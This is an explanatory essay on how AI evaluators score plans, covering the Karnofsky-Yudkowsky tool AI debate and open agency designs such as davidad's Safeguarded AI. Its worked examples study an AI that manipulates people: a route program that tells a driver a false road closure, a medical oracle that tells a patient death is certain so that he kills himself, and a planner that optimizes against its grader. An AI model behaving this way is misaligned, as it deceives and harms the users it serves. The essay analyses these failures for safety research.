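# Evaluators that score plan descriptions and evaluators that score predicted outcomes

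## How a propose-and-select system works, and what its evaluator can score

A propose-and-select system is an AI system that decides what to do by generating several candidate plans, scoring each one and choosing the highest-scoring one. Some robot controllers work this way, simulating many possible movements before making one. A chatbot also works this way when it drafts ten answers to a question and a second model picks the best. Some of these systems score the plan as written, while others first predict what the plan would bring about and score that prediction.

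AI safety researchers care about the difference because they worry about systems that pursue goals. A machine that competently steers the world towards some state may take routes that its designers did not foresee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) names acquiring resources and self-preservation as possible steps along the way. Whether a machine that only prefers well-written plans is safer depends on what the whole system's choices respond to, which may not be clear from the evaluator's input.

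### The loop

The *proposer* generates the candidates. It may be a language model, a random generator of movements or a person. The *evaluator* scores or ranks each candidate. A selection step, often a single line of code, keeps the top candidate, and the *executor* carries it out. The executor may be a robot arm, a program with access to a web browser or the staff of an organisation. Many systems then observe the new situation and repeat the process, while others run once and produce a document.

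A human can fill any of these roles, and one neural network can fill several. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A single model did the whole task, with no code separating the proposer from the evaluator. The researchers also measured separately how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it judged the height of a given arrangement, how well it chose among arrangements and, for a harder version of the task, how reliably it built a prescribed one.

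### Two scoring rules

Let p stand for the text of a plan. A *description evaluator* computes its score from that text and nothing else:

score(p) = s(p)

The function s may be a checklist, a neural network or a person's opinion. An *outcome evaluator* needs two more ingredients. One is P(w | p), the probability that the world ends up in state w if the executor carries out p. The other is U(w), a number for how good state w is. The score is the average of U over the possible results, with each result weighted by its probability:

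score(p) = Σ_w P(w | p) × U(w)

The probabilities come from a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In practice, systems simulate a few futures, or only the most likely one, and score those instead of summing over every possible state of the world.

An outcome evaluator can go wrong if P is inaccurate, so that the forecast differs from the measured outcome (what happens when someone carries out the plan). It can also go wrong if U leaves out something people care about. A description evaluator makes no forecast, but it may give its highest score to a plan that would achieve nothing, or to one that scores well only because of its wording.

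Description evaluators differ in what they assess. Some judge style, such as clear headings, a confident tone or a tidy timeline. Others check the steps, for example whether the budget adds up or whether any step breaks a rule, which requires understanding the plan but not forecasting its results. A third kind, human or machine, reads the plan, imagines what would happen and writes down only a single score. It internally applies something like a rough version of the outcome formula. All three kinds take in text and produce a score, so an engineer who knows only that an evaluator takes plan texts as input does not yet know what its scores depend on.

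### Any such loop is an optimizer

Part of the vocabulary for these systems comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer depends only on the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle well, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a good way to close a bottle.

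A loop that scores plan texts meets every part of this definition. The proposer's drafts make up the search space, generating and ranking them is the search, and s is the objective, present in the system as the component that returns the score. The definition does not restrict what the objective is a function of, so a loop that ranks plans by the elegance of their prose is as much an optimizer as one that ranks them by predicted lives saved.

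A propose-and-select system may be a weak optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, the number of times a search halves the space of candidates, so keeping the best of three drafts provides about 1.6 bits and keeping the best of 1,024 provides ten. If the evaluator is a person, the objective is part of the system only if the system includes that person.

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer. It arises when a training process, such as the gradient descent that adjusts a neural network's weights, searches for a model that performs well and finds one that runs its own search, with an objective that no programmer wrote. A hand-built loop does not qualify, because a programmer wrote the search that joins the proposer and the evaluator, even if training produced both. Hubinger and colleagues similarly call TreeQN, a learning agent with a tree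 search built into its network, an optimizer "by design", and then imagine another agent that learns a similar search without having it built in.

The boundary is somewhat unclear even in the paper itself. It later refers to "the mesa-optimizer" in a system with a hard-coded search and a trained objective, and it acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. A proposer that is a large trained network might also contain a mesa-optimizer, but that would be a property of the proposer, with or without the loop around it.

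Calling the loop an optimizer establishes that it searches, but determining whether the search has anything to do with the world beyond the text requires a different test.

### Would it choose differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

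In Kenton and colleagues' smallest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn of the change before it settles on a rule, for instance over many repeated trials, because a change it didn't know about would test its knowledge, not whether it wants cheese.

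A system is *outcome-directed* if its choice would change when the consequences of its options changed. An outcome evaluator seems to make a propose-and-select system outcome-directed almost by construction, because the effects of a plan enter the outcome formula as P(w | p). Changing those effects changes the scores, and a large enough change in the scores changes the choice. Kenton and colleagues assume the same formula, in different notation, as an agent's decision rule. A description evaluator seems to rule out outcome-directedness, because the expression s(p) contains neither w nor P. If s stays fixed, the system selects the same text even when the effects of every plan change.

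Holding s fixed is a problem because some person or process made s, perhaps with effects in mind. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat attached to a heater that now cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as one. They treat reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the same way. A frozen policy does not adapt to a changed environment, but the training process would produce a different policy there. Description evaluators can be in the thermostat's position. If a panel of editors favours the kind of plan that worked last year, its preferences carry information about effects and will change, after a delay, when the effects do. A direct value scorer, which predicts no result but has learned from data about results,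 raises the same issue in a purer form.

Kenton and colleagues use this point to criticise a published safety proposal that their co-author Tom Everitt had helped write. The proposal was that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. This was meant to remove its incentive to nudge people towards more predictable opinions. But user models are usually built from past click data. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, then the model, then the predicted clicks, then the recommendations. People's actual reactions would therefore still affect the recommendations indirectly. Kenton and colleagues allow that a user model built some other way might prevent this, but the proposal's original diagram did not distinguish the two cases.

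Kenton and colleagues also consider the actor-critic design, a standard arrangement in reinforcement learning that pairs an evaluator with a selector. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If the critic's estimates are held fixed, the actor does not respond to changes in the world, but the critic does, because training moves its estimates towards the rewards actually received. A diagram that treats the critic as the only decision-maker implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion wrong, because the actor and critic jointly have that incentive. This suggests judging a propose-and-select system as a whole, since a selector that always takes the top-scoring option selects for whatever the scores track.

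Any such verdict depends on which variables one includes, as Kenton and colleagues say. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends the general thesis that every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. Here, choosing a frame means deciding whether the people who trained the evaluator belong to the system and whether the score itself is an outcome. A loop that ranks texts would choose differently if its evaluator's scoring changed, so it is plainly goal-directed with respect to its own score. The contested question is whether it is also goal-directed with respect to states of the world other than the text and its score.

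In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build this relativity into a graded measure, whereas the causal test gives only a yes or no. Their score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular variable than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see which side the cheese is on. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. If it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. They also prove that the score is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect. A plan that nobody carries out and that influences nobody is therefore no evidence of a goal in the world, however well the loop selected it.

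*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same causal idea but defines agents more strictly, requiring an "outcome model", some representation of how actions relate to outcomes. This rules out any system without one, whatever its choices respond to. The causal test alone is more useful here because it lets experiments determine whether such a system is an agent.

The experiment has two parts. In the first, the experimenter changes the facts and makes the new ones available to the evaluator, but leaves the text of every plan the same. In the second, the experimenter rewords a plan but keeps its steps. Scores that change in the first part depend on the plans' effects, and scores that change in the second depend on how the plans are described.

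In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments close to both on a single agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way across a grid drawn in text characters. They reflected the grid, rotated it, transposed it and swapped the start with the goal, which changed how the grid looked but not how difficult the task was. None of their performance measures changed significantly. In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

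So the agent's behaviour depended mostly on what the key was useful for, and partly on whether a key was present at all. Results of the checks can be a matter of degree, and they can also mislead, because a system may lack the skill to notice a change in consequences. Everitt and colleagues emphasize this distinction between ability and goal-directedness. They found that most of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, failed to use their abilities fully on at least some tasks.

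### An invented example: the clinic

Suppose patients at a clinic miss 20% of their appointments, and the manager wants a plan to lower that rate. The proposer offers three plans: plan A is a polished awareness campaign, plan B sends text-message reminders, and plan C removes any patient who misses visits from the clinic's list. A description evaluator scores the text of each plan out of ten. An outcome evaluator predicts the share of appointments that patients will miss and sets U to minus that share, so fewer missed appointments mean a higher score. Its world model assigns plan B a 70% chance of lowering the rate to 10% and a 30% chance of leaving it at 20%, for an expected rate of 13%.

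| Text score / predicted rate of missed appointments | At the start | Phone numbers out of date | Plan A reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: awareness campaign | 9 / 19% | 9 / 19% | 5 / 19% |
| B: text-message reminders | 6 / 13% | 6 / 20% | 6 / 13% |
| C: striking patients off | 7 / 8% | 7 / 8% | 7 / 8% |
| Description evaluator picks | A | A | C |
| Outcome evaluator picks | C | C | C |

At the start, the description evaluator picks the campaign, which reads best but would do almost nothing. The outcome evaluator picks C, and its forecast may be accurate, since a patient who is no longer on the list cannot miss an appointment. The fault is in U, which counts only missed appointments. Even if the world model predicted that some of these people would end up in an emergency ward, U would give those states no weight in the sum. If U had subtracted a further 6 points for patients left without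 a doctor, C would have scored −14 and B would have won with −13. A description evaluator with a simple rule against refusing care would have rejected C from its text, without a forecast.

Suppose now that nearly all the phone numbers on file are out of date. Plan B's text score stays at 6 because its text has not changed, but its predicted rate goes back up to 20% because the reminders reach hardly anyone. The outcome evaluator still picks C, so the final choice does not change. If C were unavailable, the choice would move from B to A. The change in B's predicted rate assumes that the world model includes the state of the phone list. If it does not, the prediction stays at 13% and the clinic discovers the problem from the measured outcome. The check also identifies a reader who silently imagines results when scoring the text. That reader would lower plan B's score after learning about the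 phone numbers, even though the text is the same.

For the second check, someone rewrites plan A in flat prose but keeps every step. Its text score falls from 9 to 5, and its predicted rate stays at 19%. The description evaluator now picks C, so both evaluators choose the same plan for unrelated reasons. A single choice is therefore poor evidence of what a system selects for. The checks also don't sort every evaluator neatly. The scores of an evaluator that judges only a plan's steps would not change in either check, and an outcome evaluator's scores might change in the second if its world model were a language model that predicts better results for better prose.

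### Two claims to test

The first claim is that a propose-and-select system is outcome-directed only if its evaluator scores predicted consequences. A counterexample would be a system whose evaluator predicts nothing, but whose choices still change when the consequences of the options change and their descriptions do not. The choices might change immediately, or only after someone retrains the evaluator. The thermostat example suggests judging these cases separately, with the first verdict applying to the finished system and the second to the system together with its training.

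The second claim is that when an evaluator judges the text alone, the system's effective objective remains about its outputs. The effective objective is whatever the system's choices tend to increase. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to optimize, based on its behaviour. A text-judging loop would support the claim if it ignored every change in the facts, even when given the new facts. The claim fails if the choices of such a loop, or of a model trained on its scores, consistently push some state of the world in one direction and change when a different plan is needed to achieve the same result.

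## Karnofsky's tool AI: plans chosen by predicted outcome, then only reported

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across all intellectual tasks. He thought the Institute assumed that an AGI would pursue goals in the world, and he proposed a program that would work out the best course of action and then only report it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over the idea in a phone call and several weeks of emails, in which Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, defended the Institute's work. The program's evaluator scores predicted outcomes, but the program outputs only a description of the plan, so the proposal is a good test of whether scoring outcomes is enough to make a system steer the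 world.

### The program, line by line

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, the software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, and the screen shows the best one. If the driver dislikes it, she can insist on a particular road and run the search again. The software doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky pictured the same arrangement for any goal at all, and in an email of 18 May 2011 he wrote it as a short program. In simplified notation:

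```
1  U = scoring rule built from the user's request
2  for each action a in A:
3      w = predict(a, D)
4      s = U(w)
5      if s is the highest score so far, keep a
6  report(the action kept)
```

Line 1 turns a request into a scoring rule, U. For a driver in a hurry, U might be minus the travel time. Karnofsky assumed that this step would interpret what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. Line 2 goes through A, a fixed list of all possible actions. Line 3 predicts what each action would lead to, using D, a fixed body of data larger than any human could process. He thought only this step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he imagined it predicting the way humans do, but on better hardware. Line 4 scores each predicted outcome, and line 5 keeps the action whose outcome scores highest. Line 6 breaks that plan into parts and displays the predictions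 for different times and conditions, much as a route map does.

Lines 3 and 4 form an outcome evaluator that uses one predicted outcome instead of a weighted average over many. Someone who saw only the screen could not tell this program from one that ranks plans by how well their descriptions read.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reduced the difference between a *tool* and an *agent* to one instruction. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can build either version. He claimed that the tool would have no reason to mislead its user, but he agreed in the emails that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous damage with it, for example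 by asking for superweapons.

### Carrying out a plan and showing it

A plan can affect the world because somebody carries it out, or because somebody reads it. A driver who follows a route arrives at a certain time. A driver who sees the route on a screen may follow it, ignore it or stop trusting the software. The outcome formula covers the first kind of effect, because P(w | p) assumes that someone carries out the plan. To score the second kind, an evaluator would keep U and use the probability of each result once the user has read a message m:

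value of showing m = Σ_w P(w | the user reads m) × U(w)

Karnofsky's program picks the action that would be best if someone carried it out, and a fixed procedure then turns that action into a message. To make the program score the effects of showing a message, a programmer would have to change three lines. Line 2 would search possible messages instead of possible actions. Line 3 would need a model of the user to predict what she would believe and do after reading each message. Line 6 would show the winning message unchanged, because the search would have selected its wording.

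Suppose a driver's usual road takes 60 minutes, route A takes 30 minutes along unfamiliar back roads, and route B takes 40 minutes on the motorway. If she rejects the advice, she takes her usual road.

| Message | Time if she follows it | Chance that she follows it | Expected time after she reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take A" | 30 min | 50% | 45 min |
| "Take B" | 40 min | 90% | 42 min |
| "Take A, your usual road is closed" (false) | 30 min | 100% | 30 min |

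Karnofsky's program compares 30 minutes with 40 and reports route A. A program that scores the effects of showing the driver each output compares the figures in the last column and chooses a false statement. If its programmers barred false statements, it would recommend B, the slower route, because she is more likely to accept it. These differences all come from the prediction step, since U is minus the travel time in every case.

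Karnofsky's description implies that line 3 predicts the effects of carrying out an action, but the code doesn't specify this. A commenter on Karnofsky's text asked whether the function predicts what happens if humans implement the action or if the computation outputs it. If D consists mostly of records of plans that people read and then chose to follow, the predictions of a function that learns from those records may also include some effects of showing people a plan, even if no one intended that.

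### Yudkowsky's four unexplained components

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the program sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. He counted four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had yet said how they would work: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planning method and the explanation to the user.

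The planning problem begins at line 2 because no program can go through every possible action. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. A program that can score candidates exactly may still not find the best one. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. The plan a realistic program reports would therefore depend on which plans its search finds easily, as well as on U.

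The explanation step matters more to what the evaluator scores. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason would be a search tree of billions of move sequences. A more capable program might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, users would demand understandable plans and write that demand into the utility function. But whether a plan is understandable depends on the reader's mind, so the program would have to predict how the reader responds to each explanation. It would then be scoring the effects of showing the explanation.

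Karnofsky answered in the comments that the utility function should play no part in the explanation. One fixed procedure would print the plan, and another would answer questions about its effects. Yudkowsky doubted that this could work for a superhuman planner. He thought that explaining something well may require reasoning about which statements will help people understand and which will mislead them. He allowed that a design without such reasoning was "not unthinkable", but expected it to be hard to build.

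His more persuasive point was that every action has too many effects to list, so the procedure must choose which to report. Suppose a plan to free up computer storage works by overwriting everyone's music collections. A procedure that has no information about the value of music might leave the overwriting out of its report. Choosing well requires a model of what the user cares about, which is one of the unexplained components. It doesn't require predicting what the user will do after reading the report. A fixed procedure could produce dangerously incomplete reports, but it wouldn't search for omissions that influence the reader.

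Another commenter suggested changing the world model instead, replacing the user in it with someone who always follows the program's recommendations. The program would find the best instructions for this imaginary person and show them to the real user. If the goal were to make the user happy, the program would openly tell her to take drugs, because tricking someone who always obeys would not improve the predicted outcome. When the user always obeys, showing an instruction has the same value as carrying it out, at least if reading it has no other effects. Yudkowsky called the idea ingenious "in a certain sense" but would not have implemented it literally, because consequences in the altered model might differ systematically from those in the true one.

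### The patient who is told that death is certain

Yudkowsky took his main example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he can't get rid of it, that he will unavoidably die soon and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will react by killing himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

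Yudkowsky presented this as a failure of an evaluator that scores the accuracy of the predictions explained to the human, rather than how good the outcome is for him. The patient does die soon, but only because he read the report. An evaluator that checks whether his beliefs match what later happens gives a self-fulfilling forecast the highest score.

A preference for accuracy does not fully explain why this answer wins, because "take this medicine and you will recover" could be just as accurate. The patient asked for the disease to be gone at the lowest cost and did not say that he wanted to survive, so death scores as well as a cure and costs less. The failure therefore requires both a U that leaves out survival and an evaluator that scores the effects of showing the answer, and an accuracy requirement does not prevent it.

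Suppose the evaluator scores only the end result, correctly defined as a living and healthy patient, and ignores accuracy. The grim forecast then scores poorly, but if the patient dislikes taking pills, a false warning that he will die within a month without them may score higher than the truth because it gets him to take them. Yudkowsky described the general failure as the program saying something false because acting on it leads to what the program defines as a good outcome. He added that if the score were the person's happiness, the search would favour messages that convince people to take drugs.

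Karnofsky's original program would handle the patient's question differently, even with the same careless U. Line 3 would predict what happens if the patient dies, line 4 would give that outcome the top score, and line 6 would report that the best way to get rid of the disease is to die. The patient could see that this was terrible advice and ask again, specifying that he wants to live. The mistake in U is like the one at the clinic that lowered its rate of missed appointments by removing patients from its list. Karnofsky's design gives the user a chance to catch the mistake if the report shows the harmful part of the plan. A complicated plan might hide that part, as in the music collections example.

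One commenter proposed forbidding self-fulfilling prophecies. Another replied that a planner's purpose is to find a self-fulfilling prophecy that something good will happen. For example, "Take the 8:15 train and you will arrive by nine" comes true only because the traveller acts on it. A ban would have to distinguish helpful predictions of this kind from harmful ones by something other than accuracy, since both can be accurate.

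### Whether such a program wants anything

Karnofsky argued that it is a category error to say his program "wants" something. Neither the calculation nor the report, alone or together, instructs the program to maximise anything in the world. He contrasted his program with the oracles the Institute had discussed, which he understood as agents that humans either confine to a box or give a carefully designed wish to answer questions helpfully.

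The program Karnofsky wrote calculates which action would maximise a quantity. It is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches for high-scoring actions. But Karnofsky was right that the calculation does not itself increase the quantity, just as finding the fastest route does not take anyone to their destination.

Tallinn suspected that goals might be present anyway. In the Karnofsky and Tallinn emails, he gave the example of an oracle that implicitly maximises the probability that its answer is true. He also asked what an oracle would do with an extremely hard question, such as whether P = NP. He assumed that it would prefer a future in which it had found the answer, and worried about what it might do to get there. None of Karnofsky's six steps scores the program's own progress, and the program's data are fixed, so such a preference would have to arise inside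 one of the unspecified functions. Tallinn was concerned about the prediction function.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had answered a different proposal. The commenter Vaniver wrote that the *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* still seemed to be about agents, whereas a tool is a decision support system that takes in data and returns a recommendation. Another noted that Google Maps has no concept of a user, and imagined an advanced AI that has the concept but is indifferent to the user and produces printouts that someone happens to read. Others defended Yudkowsky on the grounds that Karnofsky had said he meant a general system. They argued that displaying a route is easy only because programmers worked out in advance how to do it, while a general program would have to find ways to communicate answers in every field.

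The critics were right about the patient, because that answer can be chosen only if the evaluator scores the effects of showing it. Their case was weaker on the explanation step, where Yudkowsky identified a practical reason developers might start scoring those effects.

The commenters' clearest test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, connected only to a monitor. One commenter regarded this as a tool. Another argued that it was still an agent because it would choose what to display by how well the display served its goals. A version that identified the best action and showed it on the monitor, without choosing the display to serve a goal, would count as a tool. Another comment described the difference as "optimizing the output or merely outputting optimization".

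### Does the program steer the world?

If a bridge closes and the data include the closure, Karnofsky's program reports a different route. Its choice therefore depends on the consequences of carrying out the plans, which is what the causal test for outcome-directedness seems to require. But the program's only action is to show a message, and its choice does not depend on the consequences of showing it.

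Suppose a driver always takes whichever of routes A and B the program does not recommend, and the program has data showing this. Karnofsky's program still recommends A, so he spends 40 minutes on B. A program that scored the effects of showing a route would recommend B, so he would take A and arrive in 30 minutes. Kenton and colleagues' mouse would adapt in the same way. If it knew that the ice always carried it in the opposite direction, it would set off to the left to reach cheese on the right. So a system that scores predicted outcomes is outcome-directed only if it scores the outcomes of its own actions.

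The verdict changes if the system includes whoever acts on the report. When a driver follows the directions, closing the bridge changes where the car goes, so the program and driver together are outcome-directed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply identified this combination of human and tool as the agent. Software can also carry out the plan, although Eric Drexler's later designs assign planning and execution to separate roles. Tallinn imagined a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks the oracle which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding a loop to maximise an explicit goal would probably be trivial. Lines 1 to 5 would stay the same, but the program would output the action itself instead of advice, so its scores would directly affect the world.

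People may have strong reasons to make that change. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply gave an argument associated with the essayist Gwern Branwen, that tools come under pressure to become agents because agents are faster. If a human takes up 10% of the time in a loop, even an infinitely fast machine can make the loop only ten times faster unless it takes over the human's part too. The commenter proposed testing this by checking a decade later whether autonomous drones were doing work that only piloted drones did when the comment was written. This pressure affects who executes the plan and doesn't require changing what the evaluator scores.

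Widespread use could change the evaluator too. Another commenter pointed out that if many people follow Google Maps, its answers shape the traffic, and that coordinating those answers would be an obvious feature to add. A reply to a similar comment said that the software planned each driver's route separately, without considering its effect on other drivers. But a route that is fastest for one driver may be jammed if ten thousand drivers receive it. To keep the program's forecasts accurate, the developers would have to predict how showing its recommendations would affect traffic. If they also used those predictions to choose between recommendations, the program would be steering the city's traffic even though it only displayed routes.

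## Open agency designs: which component predicts consequences

In Karnofsky's program, only the evaluator made predictions. Later designs split the work among many AI systems, any of which might contain information about what a plan would do. Two of these designs are called "open agency". Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed one. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed the other while he and Drexler were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Both designs separate planning from action, but davidad specifies the evaluator in detail and Drexler says little about it.

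### Drexler's division of labour

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler proposes a model of advanced AI that resembles the way a large organisation builds a factory or develops a drug. He argues against picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In his model, people write a prompt that gives the goal and limits on time and money. Several generative models, such as large language models, respond with many different plans, and independent critics, which may also be AI systems, compare them. AI systems help to evaluate and explain the options, but people choose the plan, as Drexler made explicit in a follow-up. Separate systems each carry out a bounded piece of it, and others monitor the results so that the plan can change along the way.

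One very capable model could fill all of these roles under different prompts. Drexler expects that separating them will make imperfectly aligned models less dangerous, because no single process sets the goal, writes the plan and acts on it. He makes an exception for tasks such as driving and board games, where a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble.

In a single agent, the plan may exist only as numbers inside a neural network. In an open agency, the proposer has to write the plan down because another component will carry it out. Drexler infers that other components must be able to interpret the description, and that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". He also says poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, a rule a critic can apply without predicting a plan's outcome. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* replied that any sensible single-agent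 design would also write out its plans, and that one must inspect the system that produced the plan as well as read the plan.

Drexler doesn't say whether the critics judge the text of a plan or its projected results. A critic of a factory plan might check that the budget adds up and the permits are in order, or simulate the construction to predict when the factory would open. One commenter who defended the design assumed that the critics would compare both the plans and their "projected outcomes" with what people want.

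Drexler is clearer about the proposers. He says that language models learn world models by predicting text, and that similar models with better world models could produce better plans. A better world model helps only if the proposer uses it to write plans that are more likely to work, so expected results shape the plans before any critic sees them. Monitoring systems later report measured outcomes as the work proceeds. The whole system would therefore respond to outcomes even if every critic judged only prose.

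### davidad's formal world model

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which someone could cause a catastrophe with AI, without causing one itself. His procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems called modellers turn scientific data into a formal world model, which is a description of the world precise enough for a computer to prove things about it. People review the model much as programmers review code. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the model allows but that would surprise a human.
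2. Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people write requirements in the language of the world model. The requirements apply to *trajectories*, meaning sequences of states of the world over time. Some elicitors look for trajectories that meet every requirement but that people would hate. At the clinic, a search of this kind should find the plan to strike patients off the list.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for policies that do well inside the world model. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A simulator feeds the search with ways in which the current policy could go wrong.
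4. A checking algorithm proves limits on how badly a policy could perform according to the model. AI can speed up the checker but cannot affect whether its answer is correct.
5. A further program picks a compromise among the policies, one that nobody could improve for themselves without making someone else worse off. Representatives of the people affected read reports on what would happen with and without it, and vote on whether to deploy it.
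6. The deployed policy works at a high level and delegates detailed tasks to narrow policies that run for a short time.

Steps 3 to 5 all evaluate outcomes, but step 4 differs from the outcome formula used so far, which averages over the results that a single world model predicts. davidad's world model is a whole set C of probability distributions, because science leaves some probabilities unknown. For a policy π, the checker seeks a bound on the worst case in the set:

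guarantee(π) = the lowest value, over all P in C, of P(requirements hold | π)

Suppose two programs could control a power grid, and the set contains three models of how the grid behaves. The requirement is no blackout this year.

| Chance of no blackout | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller X | 99.99% | 99.99% | 97.5% | 99.16% | 97.5% |
| Controller Y | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

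An evaluator that averages over the models prefers X. If people demand a guarantee of 98%, X fails and Y passes. The guarantee is useful only if at least one model in the set is close to reality.

A commenter on davidad's proposal explained this with the task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell, with no other large effect on the world. If a hostile program found a policy with a harmful side effect, some model in the set should represent that side effect, and the policy would fail. The commenter, who was summarising the idea and not defending it, listed two obvious difficulties. The first is that finding a suitable policy may be about as hard as building and aligning an AGI. The second is that whatever finds the policy is also searching for holes in the theorem. This is related to what the researcher Alex Turner calls grader-optimization, in which an agent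 aims at a high evaluation instead of the thing the evaluation is meant to measure.

davidad thought people couldn't be relied on to pick good proposals by reading them, because they judge outcomes inconsistently and are even worse at judging plans. He hoped for a cautious requirement that limits the worst harms and secures a minimum of good, rather than a formalisation of everything people value. For instance, it could require that everyone can still afford at least their previous standard of living. He compared this to the way laws clearly prohibit certain bad acts.

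### What became of it at ARIA

In March 2024 davidad marked this draft as largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, the research programme he was directing at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. He still considered the programme an open agency architecture. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which lists him first among its authors, describes a broader family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof.

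Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only with a proven limit on the probability of serious harm. He argued that the specification has to refer to the world, because one that mentions only an AI system's inputs and outputs can define some useful properties, such as resistance to slightly altered inputs, but not physical safety. To require that nobody gets hurt, the specification must mention people, and the verifier then needs a model of what happens to them.

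This is a strong argument against relying on a description evaluator for a guarantee. Description rules can still be useful, but a rule such as a ban on refusing care at the clinic limits only the harms its author foresaw.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that part went to tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

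Ammann judges in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026 for ARIA's programme of that name, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will then attack the software.

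The evaluator still scores outcomes. Ammann's example is a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes certificates that prove a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. However, there is now less hope that all powerful AI would have to be evaluated this way.

The move to software also narrows the gap between the two kinds of evaluator, because for some software, judging the text with enough rigour amounts to predicting the outcome. The text of a program determines its behaviour much more tightly than the text of a business plan determines a company's profits. davidad suggested a firewall as a first demonstration. The checker for a firewall reads the program's text and proves which messages the firewall will let through, given certain assumptions about the hardware and the attacker.

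### Veedrac's paperclip script

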